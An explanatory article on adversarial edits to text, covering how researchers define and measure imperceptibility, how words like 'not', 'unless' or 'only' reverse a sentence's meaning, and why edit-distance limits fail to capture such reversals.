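# One-word edits that reverse a sentence's meaning, and how the perceptibility of adversarial changes to text is measured

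## What is an adversarial edit to text, and why is "too small to notice" hard to define?

"The drug is now safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" differ by one letter but contradict each other. Such pairs complicate research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get them wrong. Researchers have often assumed that a small alteration leaves the input's content unchanged, an assumption taken from work on images, where it mostly holds.

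An adversarial edit to text might be a changed letter, a swapped word or an added phrase. The person making it may want a spam filter to pass a message, or a program that sorts film reviews to label a negative one as positive. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. They observe that much of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and changes it a little. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change, "often with only minimal perturbation".

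### Images: a change nobody can see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried, and in one set of photographs the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

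A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a faster method and a clear rule for what counts as small. No pixel's value may change by more than a fixed amount ε, or ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, where η is the change to the whole image. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's error, then changes it by ε in that direction. In their demonstration ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The result, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, is a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. These small changes add up across the image. In a simple linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, the output changes by ε·m·n, so with enough pixels the output can change a lot while every pixel stays within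 its limit.

For images, then, a limit of ε keeps the change too small for people to see and ensures that the picture still shows the same thing. Szegedy and colleagues took the second effect as a premise, stating that a small perturbation cannot change the category of the object in an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with a panda and two pictures that look identical to the human eye.

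Even in images, a small change can alter what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. But people can see that change, and it is hard to think of a photograph that would show something else if no pixel's value changed by more than 0.007.

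### Text has no faint noise

Text consists of discrete symbols, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount the way they can shift a pixel's value by 0.007. No letter is halfway between "w" and "t". A language model reads text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words, and each token is an entry in a fixed list. "Now" and "not" are separate entries, so an attacker can only swap one for the other or leave it alone.

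A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and some researchers have tested models by changing those numbers slightly. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that almost all of the resulting lists correspond to no word, so nobody could type them. They add that the numbers for "good" and "bad" are often close together, so a small change can turn one word into its opposite.

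Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe the standard problem as finding the altered input x′ that minimizes the distance ‖x − x′‖ from the original input x while the model gives the two different labels. For images, this distance can be computed by subtracting pixel values, but it is unclear what to subtract when the inputs are sentences.

Visibility differs too, because anyone who can read will find the difference between the two drug sentences when they are side by side. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an indistinguishable change has no clear counterpart in text, since two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Lookalike characters are an exception, as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a" is invisible in most fonts. The survey *Adversarial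 Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) goes further and calls changes to either letters or words obvious. That seems too strong for readers who have only the altered version, because "not" is as ordinary a word as "now".

The larger difference is that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, as Jia and Liang (2017) observe in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They contrast two kinds of error. A model is over-sensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning has stayed the same, such as by giving two near-identical pictures different labels. Their text example pairs "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a sentence in which someone called Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. A model that treats these sentences as interchangeable is over-stable, because it keeps its answer even though the meaning has changed. Answering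 "yes" to "May children take this drug?" after both drug sentences would be an over-stable error.

### Letters, words and tokens

Attackers can edit characters, words or tokens, and an edit that is small in one unit can be large in another. Changing "now" to "not" changes one character, one word and, in most models' vocabularies, one token. Adding "not" to "The drug is safe for children" adds one word but four characters, counting the space. Misspelling "children" changes few characters, but it may split a single token into several unfamiliar ones, making the model's input quite different.

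*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) sorts most attacks into character-level and token-level families. Both replace, insert or delete a few characters or tokens, which keeps the edit distance low. Edit distance is the smallest number of these operations needed to turn one text into the other. A low edit distance does not limit an edit's effect. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) defines a one-word substitution by a position in the sentence and a new word for it, which can be any word in the vocabulary. Its example turns "I love you" into "I the you".

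Changing one character can reverse a sentence's meaning if it produces another correct word, as when "now" becomes "not". Character edits seem safer than word edits because readers can usually recover the intended word from a typo, but in this case they see no typo to correct. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the same problem in text-to-image systems, where a one-character change can turn one word into another and make the system draw a different object. Following earlier work, they forbid edits that create a new English word. Under this rule, an attacker may change "now" to "nuw", but changing it to "not" is forbidden.

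### Three questions inside one word

When researchers call an edit to text "imperceptible", they may mean any of several things. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates attacks that aim to look the same from attacks that aim to mean the same. The second group needs dividing again, because many studies check only whether people would still give the text the same task label, such as "positive review" or "sports news". That gives three questions:

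- Does the text keep its task label? This is label preservation, which many papers call validity.
- Does it still say the same thing? This is meaning preservation.
- Does a reader notice that someone has changed it?

The answers can easily differ. In the examples below, the police headline comes from *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting altered text, and the "wherefore" case comes from Morris and colleagues.

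| Edit | Task | Same label? | Same meaning? | Suspicious by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "now safe for children" → "not safe for children" | Topic: health or sport | Yes | No | No |
| "the movie was good" → "the movie was not good" | Sentiment: positive or negative | No | No | No |
| "fraud squad chief" → "hoax battalion leiter" | News topic | Yes | No | Yes |
| "why" → "wherefore" | Modern or Early Modern English | No | Yes | Depends on the words around it |

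Adding "not" to a text usually leaves its topic label unchanged, since an article about a drug's dangers is as much about medicine as one about its safety, but it usually changes a sentiment label. Whether an edit changes the label also depends on which part of the text determines the label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does when "great" is replaced with "bad", because the support comes from the second half of the sentence. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) allows for both meaning-changing edits that keep the label and those that change it.

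Confusing the questions can cause a model's correct answer to be recorded as a failure. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes a negative review in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A classifier that answers "positive" has classified the edited sentence correctly. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) points out that without a rule that edits must preserve the correct label, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, because an attacker could swap "amazing" for "awful" and count the changed answer as a success. The people who checked a sample of *TCAB*'s texts rated only sentiment or toxicity, and the paper calls label preservation a narrow part of preserving meaning.

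Whether readers notice an edit depends on whether they can see the original text. Gilmer and colleagues call a change "indistinguishable" if nobody could detect it even by comparing it with the original, and an input "non-suspicious" if it only has to look real. The edited sentence "The drug is not safe for children" fails the first test and passes the second. Outside a laboratory, readers seldom have the original, so the second test is often more realistic.

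Belinkov and Glass point out that a person's ability to classify an altered text correctly does not show how perceptible the changes are. It also does not show whether the meaning has survived. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) therefore asked participants about these things separately. They first saw single texts, some original and some altered, and answered questions about the label, whether the text looked altered and which words had changed. They saw each altered text with its original only in the last part, where they judged whether the meaning had survived.

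### Who decides what the right label is?

Formal definitions assume an oracle that gives every input its true label. Tramèr and colleagues write the oracle as a function O, which may also declare an input unlabelable. An adversarial example is then any input x* that an attacker creates for which the model's answer f(x*) differs from O(x*). No program has access to O, so researchers usually check instead that the model's answer differs from its answer to the original input x, f(x*) ≠ f(x), and that the alteration is small, ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. This substitute works only if no alteration of that size changes the label O assigns.

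In practice the oracle is a group of people. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered digit as a new digit when more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on a label different from the original. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also give humans the oracle's role when they apply the idea to text. Their oracle for film reviews labels "the movie was good" positive and "the movie was not good" negative, and it rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto because it isn't a judgment of a film.

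Some definitions of adversarial text use the oracle's label for the original text but not for the altered one. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) requires that the oracle and the model agree on the original text, that the model's answer change, and that the two texts count as indistinguishable under a list of chosen constraints. Only those constraints can rule out an edit that changes the correct label. If the only constraint were "change at most one word", then changing "good" to "bad" would qualify as a successful attack even when the model was right to change its answer.

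Tramèr and colleagues show why a better measure of distance is hard to find. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any input, everything with the same label lies closer than anything with a different label. With such a distance, one could always label a new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, so building the distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. For the drug sentences, a measure that reliably placed "not safe" farther from "now safe" than from any of its own paraphrases would have to handle negation.

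Asking people to judge every candidate edit is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, so attacks rely on automatic proxies. Earlier proxies mostly counted changed characters or words, and later ones are meant to score the change in meaning.

### Four requirements in place of one

Morris and colleagues define a successful adversarial example in text as one that causes the model to err and satisfies constraints of up to four kinds, rather than relying on a single notion of imperceptibility. They illustrate each kind with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

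- Meaning: the altered text should say what the original said. "A winter's day" does not.
- Grammar: the edit should not introduce errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the two texts should share most of their characters. Spelling "summer's" as "5umm3r's" and mangling other words in the same way breaks this one.
- Absence of suspicion: the text should look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but few readers would believe that Shakespeare wrote it.

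The requirements an edit must meet depend on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar, but someone distributing a pirated PDF need not avoid suspicion, because readers know that other people have handled the file and do not mind. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that fits a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

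By these standards, changing "now" to "not" scores very well. The new sentence is grammatical, differs from the original by one character, and would not seem suspicious to a reader who had never seen the original. The edit fails only to preserve the meaning, which neither a letter count nor a grammar checker can test.

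## How can one small word reverse what a sentence says?

Linguists mostly assume that a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and the structure that joins them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes this principle, known as compositionality, as a presupposition of most current work on meaning. If meaning were instead just the sum of the words, changing "now" to "not" in "The drug is now safe for children" would alter only about a seventh of the sentence's meaning.

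The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "the kitten sleeps quietly" to show how words combine into a sentence. "The" and "kitten" form one phrase, "sleeps" and "quietly" form another, and the two phrases then form the sentence. "Quietly" affects only the sleeping because it combines with "sleeps" first, but a word that joined at the last step could affect everything built before it.

Content words such as "kitten", "drug" and "safe" name things, actions and properties. Many function words name nothing and operate on a whole phrase or sentence. The philosopher Gottlob Frege treated a word like "conquered" as a function that takes two things and returns a truth value. Given Caesar and Gaul, it returns "true", and given Cicero and Gaul, it returns "false". Replacing "Caesar" with "Cicero" changes an input, and a reader needs to know some Roman history to tell whether the result changes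 too. "Not" reverses the output, so even someone who has never heard of Gaul can tell that "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Caesar did not conquer Gaul" contradict each other.

### What "not" does

The truth conditions of a sentence are the situations in which it would be true. Logicians define "not" by a table with two rows:

| "The drug is safe" | "The drug is not safe" |
|---|---|
| True | False |
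| False | True |

Only three other tables of this kind are possible. One leaves both values unchanged, one always gives "true", and one always gives "false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) points out that none of these could express opposition between two sentences.

We can sort every possible situation into two piles, one where the drug is safe and one where it isn't. The original sentence is true throughout the first pile, and the sentence with "not" is true throughout the second. If W is the set of all situations and A is the set where the original is true, the negated sentence is true in W \ A, which is everything in W outside A. One "not" has this effect on a sentence of any length, provided that it applies to the main claim.

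Adding "not" leaves part of a sentence's meaning unchanged. Frege observed that anyone who asserts "Kepler died in misery" or "Kepler did not die in misery" takes for granted that Kepler existed. Similarly, both drug sentences presuppose that there is a drug under discussion, and both concern its safety for children. Bertrand Russell thought that a negative sentence could also deny the background assumption. On his analysis, "The king of France is not bald" can mean either that France has a king who is not bald or that there is no bald king of France, perhaps because there is no king at all. The first kind of reading is much more common in ordinary use, which is why a sentence and its negation usually share a topic and most of their background assumptions.

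### Contradictory and contrary

Two sentences can be incompatible in two ways. They are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, like "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, like "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise", which are both false if Socrates has middling judgment.

"Happy" shows the same pattern. If Jones feels neutral, "Jones is happy" and "Jones is unhappy" are both false, and "Jones is not happy" is true. Being unhappy implies being not happy, but the reverse doesn't hold. This analysis, which Tessler and Franke (2020) trace to Aristotle, treats "not" as forming contradictories and "un-" as forming contraries, so "not unhappy" need not mean "happy".

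In *The Singular Square*, the linguist Laurence Horn describes a widespread tendency in everyday usage to hear a contradictory as a contrary. People who say they are "not happy" with a plan usually convey that they are rather unhappy, although the words literally leave room for indifference. But "not sad" doesn't normally convey "happy". Horn attributes this difference to politeness, because denying something good is a gentler way to say something bad.

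*Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on how people interpret negated adjectives. According to the summary in *"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024), people first interpret the adjective as if it were not negated, then shift towards the opposite meaning without quite reaching it. This fits Horn's account. A reader is likely to take "not good" as worse than neutral but milder than "bad", even though in logic it is the exact denial of "good".

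An adversarial edit reverses a sentence's meaning if the original and edited versions couldn't both be true of the same situation, whether the edited version is a contradictory or a contrary of the original. Many other edits change the meaning without reversing it, often by weakening the sentence so that the original implies the edited version but not the other way round. A weakened sentence can still mislead someone badly, even though it doesn't conflict with the original.

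### A catalogue of one-word edits

The table below applies this test to ten kinds of edit. In each entry, both sentences are assumed to be about the same people, events and time.

| Edit | Original → edited | Could both be true? | Could both be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "not" | The drug is safe → The drug is not safe | No | No | Contradictory |
| some → no | Some patients recovered → No patients recovered | No | No | Contradictory |
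| all → none | All of the patients recovered → None of the patients recovered | No | Yes, if only some did | Contrary |
| and → or | She takes aspirin and ibuprofen → She takes aspirin or ibuprofen | Yes | Yes, if she takes neither | Weaker |
| if → unless | The alarm sounds if the door is open → The alarm sounds unless the door is open | Not as people usually mean them | Yes, if the alarm is broken | Usually contrary |
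| before → after | Ana arrived before Ben → Ana arrived after Ben | No | Yes, if they arrived together | Contrary |
| to → from | This payment is to Ana → This payment is from Ana | Only if Ana paid herself | Yes, if it is between other people | Contrary in practice |
| must → may | You must take the tablets → You may take the tablets | Yes | Yes, if the tablets are forbidden | Weaker |
| Adding "un-" | Jones is happy → Jones is unhappy | No | Yes, if he is neither | Contrary |
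| Antonym | The shirt is black → The shirt is white | No | Yes, if it is grey | Contrary |

Replacing "all" with "none" does more than deny the original sentence. "All of the patients recovered" is false if even one patient didn't, and English expresses this by adding a word, as in "Not all of the patients recovered". No single English word means "not all", and Horn finds the same gap for "not always" and "not both". He reports a similar pattern in many other languages. The Old English word "nealles" appears in texts only with meanings such as "not at all", although its form suggests "not all". So someone who may only swap one word for another has to go from "all" to a word like "none".

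Replacing "some" with "no" reverses a sentence's meaning, but adding "not" to a sentence with "some" doesn't. "Some patients recovered" and "Some patients did not recover" can both be true, and someone who hears the first will often assume the second as well.

Changing "and" to "or" weakens a claim if "or" allows for both, as it does in logic. "She takes aspirin and ibuprofen" then implies "She takes aspirin or ibuprofen". In conversation, "or" often suggests "not both", and on that reading the two sentences conflict. Under negation, "and" makes the weaker claim. "She does not take aspirin or ibuprofen" normally means that she takes neither, while "She does not take aspirin and ibuprofen" can mean just that she doesn't take the two together.

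Replacing "if" with "unless", which means roughly "if not", can reverse a sentence's meaning. Read strictly, "The alarm sounds if the door is open" and "The alarm sounds unless the door is open" are compatible, because an alarm that never stopped ringing would make both true. But people who say the first usually mean that the alarm is silent otherwise. With that assumption added to both sentences, the first describes an alarm that sounds exactly when the door is open, and the second describes one that sounds exactly when it is closed. Instructions work in much the same way. A nurse who reads "Give the second dose unless the fever falls" instead of "Give the second dose if the fever falls" will do the opposite of what the doctor wanted, whether or not the fever falls.

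**Before, after, to and from** relate two things, and swapping one of these words for its opposite reverses the relation. The swap reverses the meaning of a sentence only if each event it describes happened once. "She ate before the operation" and "She ate after the operation" are both true of someone who had two meals, but Ana can't have arrived both before and after Ben if each of them arrived once. Although the two sentences about eating don't strictly contradict each other, the difference matters a great deal for a patient who was told to fast.

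Changing "must" to "may" removes an obligation and leaves a permission. "Must" implies "may", since tablets that are compulsory are also allowed. The pattern is similar when these words express how sure someone is. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) notes that "Savir must be at the party" implies that he probably is, which implies that he might be, and that neither step works in reverse. The negation of "You may go" is "You can't go", and the negation of "You must go" is "You needn't go". "You mustn't go" is a contrary of "You must go", since both are false when going is optional.

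Even a space can affect the meaning of a sentence with "can" and "not". Horn's example, "A priest can not marry", can mean that priests are forbidden to marry, as in the Roman Catholic Church, or that they are free to stay single, as in the Episcopal Church. Deleting the space gives "A priest cannot marry", which has only the first meaning.

The prefix "un-" often produces a contrary where "not" would produce a contradictory. Horn compares "It's not likely that a fair coin will land heads", which is true on one reading because the chance is only even, with "It's unlikely that a fair coin will land heads", which is false. Exceptions include "uneaten" and "unreadable", which simply mean "not eaten" and "not readable". The prefix attaches mostly to favourable or neutral words, so English has "unhappy" and "unkind" but not "unsad" or "uncruel".

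Replacing a content word with its antonym can also reverse a sentence. Some antonyms are contraries, like "black" and "white", while others have nothing in between, like "odd" and "even" for whole numbers. This kind of edit works in fewer sentences than adding "not", because the sentence has to contain a word that has an antonym. "The drug reached the market in March" has no word with an obvious antonym, but it is easy to write "The drug did not reach the market in March".

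### When "not" does less than expected

The effect of an added "not" depends on its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) mark the scope with brackets in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*: "I do not [call customer service often]." This speaker denies calling often but may well call now and then. Deleting "often" leaves the negation in place but makes the claim much stronger, because the speaker now denies calling at all.

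"Not only" is a common case where "not" has a very narrow scope. "The drug is not only safe for adults" means that the drug is safe for adults and for other people too, because "not" negates just the word "only". Deleting "only" produces "The drug is not safe for adults", which reverses the claim about adults, even though few people would think of "only" as a negation.

The scope of "not" is sometimes ambiguous. "She did not leave because she was tired" can mean that she stayed because she was tired, or that she left for some other reason, so that "not" denies only the explanation. Both readings conflict with "She left because she was tired", but under the second she still left. Readers have to rely on context to tell which meaning is intended, whereas in speech intonation often shows it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of a similar sentence, "She didn't marry him because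 he's poor".

"All that glitters is not gold" has two readings. As a proverb, it means that not everything that glitters is gold, which is the contradictory of "All that glitters is gold". Read in word order, it means that nothing that glitters is gold, which is a contrary of that sentence and is false. The added "not" reverses the sentence on either reading, but only the second rules out glittering gold. "Everybody didn't leave" has the same ambiguity, and a firefighter would need to know whether it meant that some people were still inside or that everyone was.

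With some verbs, moving "not" from one clause to another changes the meaning very little. "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it won't rain", although strictly the first is also true of someone who has no opinion. According to Horn, listeners assume that the speaker has made up their mind one way or the other, so they take denying one opinion as holding the opposite one. The same move makes a large difference with "know", because someone who says "I don't know that it will rain" admits ignorance, while someone who says "I know that it won't rain" claims knowledge.

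Finally, a second negative doesn't always undo the first. In logic it does, because applying the two-row table twice returns the original value. English departs from this in several ways:

- The negatives may cancel only in part. Someone who is "not unhappy" may be merely content, since denying a contrary leaves the middle ground open.
- The second negative may repeat the first. In many varieties of English, "I can't get no satisfaction" contains one denial, expressed twice.
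- People may lose count. "No head injury is too trivial to ignore" literally means that even the most trivial head injury can be ignored, but most readers take it as advice to ignore none of them.
- A fixed phrase may work with or without its negative. Many Americans use "I could care less" and "I couldn't care less" for the same thing.

In the last case, inserting "n't" changes the literal meaning but not the message. A program that counted every added negative as a reversal would get such sentences wrong. It would also miss reversals made by deleting a word, as can happen with "The drug is not only safe for adults".

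### "No improvement of the tumor"

Mistakes about scope have practical consequences in medicine. Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, wanted software that would highlight important findings in radiology reports so that doctors wouldn't overlook them. Radiologists often name a condition to rule it out, so highlighting every mention of "tumor" or "fracture" would raise false alarms, and too many of these lead doctors to ignore the real ones. In 6,000 reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan, 39% of the important keywords occurred in denials or in remarks unrelated to any abnormal finding.

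One of the programs they tested, NegEx, searches for trigger words such as "no" by matching text patterns, without analysing grammar. It treated "No improvement of the tumor" as "No tumor", although "no" applies to "improvement" and the tumor is still there. A system that relied on this misreading would leave "tumor" unhighlighted. The paper also mentions "No change of tumor" as a phrase that could cause the same mistake.

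NegEx made 87 errors on a test set of 1,000 reports, even after the researchers had adjusted its rules for the hospital's reports. Sixteen of the errors came from getting the scope wrong, and another 21 occurred because the program missed a trigger word. In "1.No evidence of tumor", for instance, it missed the "No" because there was no space after the full stop.

The program NegBio analyses grammar, which should help it determine scope, but it made 177 errors on the same reports. Many came from medical terms it had missed and from symbols such as "(−)", which the hospital's radiologists use for "absent". The researchers did not identify wrong scope as a main cause. ALBERT, a small language model that the team had trained on other reports from the hospital, made only 9 errors. So software can learn to handle such sentences when its training examples resemble them. A later section covers how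 well general-purpose language models handle reversing words.

An edit can also reverse a sentence without changing its negative word. Inserting "improvement of the" into "No tumor" produces "No improvement of the tumor", where "no" applies to the improvement instead of the tumor.

### Position and length

In some sentences, changing the order of two words is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this pair:

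- With no job will I be happy.
- With no job I will be happy.

The first speaker would be unhappy in any job, and the second expects to be happy without one. Both sentences contain the same seven words, but "no" applies to the whole sentence when "will" comes before "I", and only to "job" when "will" comes after it.

The effect of replacing a content word also depends on whether the word falls within the scope of a negation. Anyone who has eaten kumquats has eaten fruit, so replacing "kumquats" with "fruit" in "I've eaten kumquats" weakens the claim, and the new sentence must be true if the old one was. The same replacement in "I haven't eaten kumquats" strengthens the claim, and the new sentence could easily be false. Someone who swaps specific terms for general ones in medical notes would run into this problem, because a patient who hasn't taken aspirin may still have taken another painkiller.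 A list of safe synonyms or near-synonyms therefore can't guarantee a safe edit.

None of these effects depends on word length. Words that operate on whole phrases tend to be short because people use them often, and more frequent words tend to be shorter, a regularity linguists call Zipf's law of abbreviation. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2025) reports evidence for this law in 986 languages, about 14% of those spoken today. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) found that the law also holds for speech, with length measured in time, in the 46 languages it examined.

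The usual explanation is economy of effort. Let p(i) be the share of a text that consists of word i, and l(i) the length of that word. The average word length is then

⟨l⟩ = Σ p(i) l(i).

Taking one letter off a word lowers this average by p(i). If the word makes up one in every hundred words of text, dropping a letter shortens the text by one letter per hundred words, but if it appears once in a million words, the reduction is only one letter per million. In a language that keeps its average word length down, the most common words will therefore have the shortest forms. Ferrer-i-Cancho judges that actual languages are not very far from the theoretical optimum, citing an average efficiency of 30% or 40%, depending on the definition of an acceptable code.

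Function words are among the most common words in English because nearly every text needs them, whatever its subject. They can also be shorter than content words, which rarely have fewer than three letters. This is why "egg" and "ebb" have a double consonant that their pronunciation doesn't require, while "a", "to", "if", "or" and "no" have only one or two letters. Negation can be smaller than a word, as with English "-n't" and Japanese "-na-", which attaches to the verb. Every language can mark a sentence as negative, but few have a marker for affirmative sentences. A writer can therefore usually reverse an affirmative statement by adding one short, very common word or part of a word, and can often reverse a negative statement by removing it.

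## What do edit counts measure, and what do they miss?

Attack papers often limit how much of a text an attacker may change, most simply by capping the number of edits. A program can count edits without interpreting the text. Researchers count them in several ways, but a one-word reversal scores as a small change in all of them.

### Counting characters

The standard count is the edit distance in characters, or Levenshtein distance, which counts each insertion, deletion or substitution of one character as one edit. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. For example, "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo" (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*).

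Programs find the smallest number of edits by working up from shorter pieces of the texts. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and in the same way D(0, j) = j. For all other cases,

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if character i of the first text is the same as character j of the second, and 1 if it isn't. The three options are to delete a character, to insert one, and to keep or substitute one. For "now" and "not", this gives:

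| | (nothing) | n | o | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell holds the distance between "now" and "not", which is the smallest of three totals. Deleting "w" adds 1 edit to the 1 in the cell above, and inserting "t" adds 1 edit to the 1 in the cell on the left, so both give 2. Substituting "t" for "w" adds 1 edit to the 0 in the diagonal cell, where "no" already matches "no", for a total of 1. The two drug sentences are otherwise identical, so the distance between them is also 1.

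In an error-correcting code, a small distance between two messages is good evidence that they were meant to be the same, because the designer keeps valid messages far apart. If a received message is one symbol away from a valid message and several symbols away from all the others, the receiver can assume a transmission error and correct it. English sentences are not spaced this way. Changing one letter in "The drug is now safe for children" produces "The drug is not safe for children", which is also a valid sentence and contradicts the original.

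### Counting words

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies the same definition to words. It splits a text at its spaces and counts the deletions, insertions and substitutions of whole words. The number of word edits often differs from the number of character edits. Replacing "safe" with "dangerous" takes one word edit and seven character edits. Deleting the space between "can" and "not" in "A priest can not marry" takes one character edit but two word edits, because "cannot" replaces one of the two words and the other is deleted.

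Other papers report the share of words changed. For a text X of n words and an altered version X′, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, define

D(X, X′) = (1/n) Σ E(xᵢ, x′ᵢ),

where E is 0 if the two texts have the same word in position i and 1 if they don't. Changing "now" to "not" in the seven-word drug sentence gives 1/7, or about 14%. The paper calls this share an "edit distance" in one place and a "perturbation rate" in another, so a reader who compares papers has to check whether "edit distance" means characters, words or a proportion. The formula also needs two texts of equal length. That suits an attack like LimeAttack, which only swaps words for synonyms, but it gives no value at all for an inserted "not".

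Character distances can be adjusted for length too. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, turn the distance into a score between 0 and 1:

character score = 1 − (Levenshtein distance) / (length of the longer text).

Identical texts score 1. The drug sentence has 33 characters, including spaces, so changing "now" to "not" gives 1 − 1/33, or about 0.97.

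### Five edits to one sentence

The table below lists edits to "The drug is now safe for children" in order of character distance. The last column gives the likely answer from someone who sees only the edited sentence.

| Edit | Result | Character distance | Word distance | Meaning kept? | Easy to see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| now → not | The drug is not safe for children | 1 | 1 | No, reversed | No |
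| safe → unsafe | The drug is now unsafe for children | 2 | 1 | No, reversed | No |
| "not" inserted | The drug is now not safe for children | 4 | 1 | No, reversed | No, though a little clumsy |
| Two misspelled words | The durg is now safe for chidlren | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Full paraphrase | Children can now take the drug safely | 23 | 7 | Yes | No |

A limit of one word edit would allow all three reversals and forbid both harmless edits. The paraphrase has the largest word distance possible for two seven-word sentences, even though the two sentences share "now" and "drug", and its character score is only 0.38. A variant called the Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit instead of two, which would lower the misspellings' character distance to 2, the same as for "unsafe".

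Edit distance carries little information about meaning, and the table doesn't show that small edits do more damage to meaning than large ones. Replacing the "w" in "now" with any of the 25 other letters gives a distance of 1, and most of the results, such as "noq", are plain typos. Changing "now safe" to "not safe" also takes one character edit, but it reverses the sentence. Changing it again to "not unsafe" raises the distance from the original to 3 but mostly restores the meaning.

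Przybyła and colleagues include two one-word edits that show the same problem in realistic text. One changes a headline about radioactive dust "approaching" to dust "coming", which hardly affects the meaning. The other comes from an attack on a propaganda classifier. The original sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and describes the Trump administration as firm with Russia. After trying 26 versions, the attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier's output changed from propaganda, with 94.76% confidence, to not propaganda, with 54.65% confidence. The paper counts this as a good-quality example with a small change in meaning. The main claim is unchanged and "hysteria" is as loaded as before, so the sentence probably still counts as propaganda. But the edit reverses the relation between the two parts of the sentence, because "despite" presents the hysteria as a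 reason to doubt the claim, while "given" presents it as a reason to believe it.

One possible fix is to give some edits more weight than others. Weighted versions of the Levenshtein distance exist, and a researcher could give inserting or deleting "not" the same weight as replacing ten ordinary words. This would catch the simplest reversals, but it would fail in the cases described earlier where an added negative is harmless or where deleting "only" reverses the sentence. Fixed weights can't work in general, because the effect of an edit depends on the sentence around it.

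### How many texts lie one edit away?

A limit on edits allows a very large number of texts. In a sentence of n words, an attacker who has a vocabulary of V words can replace each word with any of V − 1 others, so there are n(V − 1) one-word substitutions. For the drug sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that makes

7 × 49,999 = 349,993.

Insertions add 399,993 texts and deletions add seven, so about 750,000 texts lie within a single word edit of the sentence. Two substitutions can produce about 52 billion. Huang and colleagues, who assume a vocabulary of 50,265, estimate that at least 4 trillion texts lie within two word edits of a typical item in a collection of short news stories.

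Most of these neighbours are nonsense, like "The drug is now Tuesday for children". But reversals are available at five of the seven positions:

- **No** drug is now safe for children.
- The drug **isn't** now safe for children.
- The drug is **never** safe for children.
- The drug is now **dangerous** for children.
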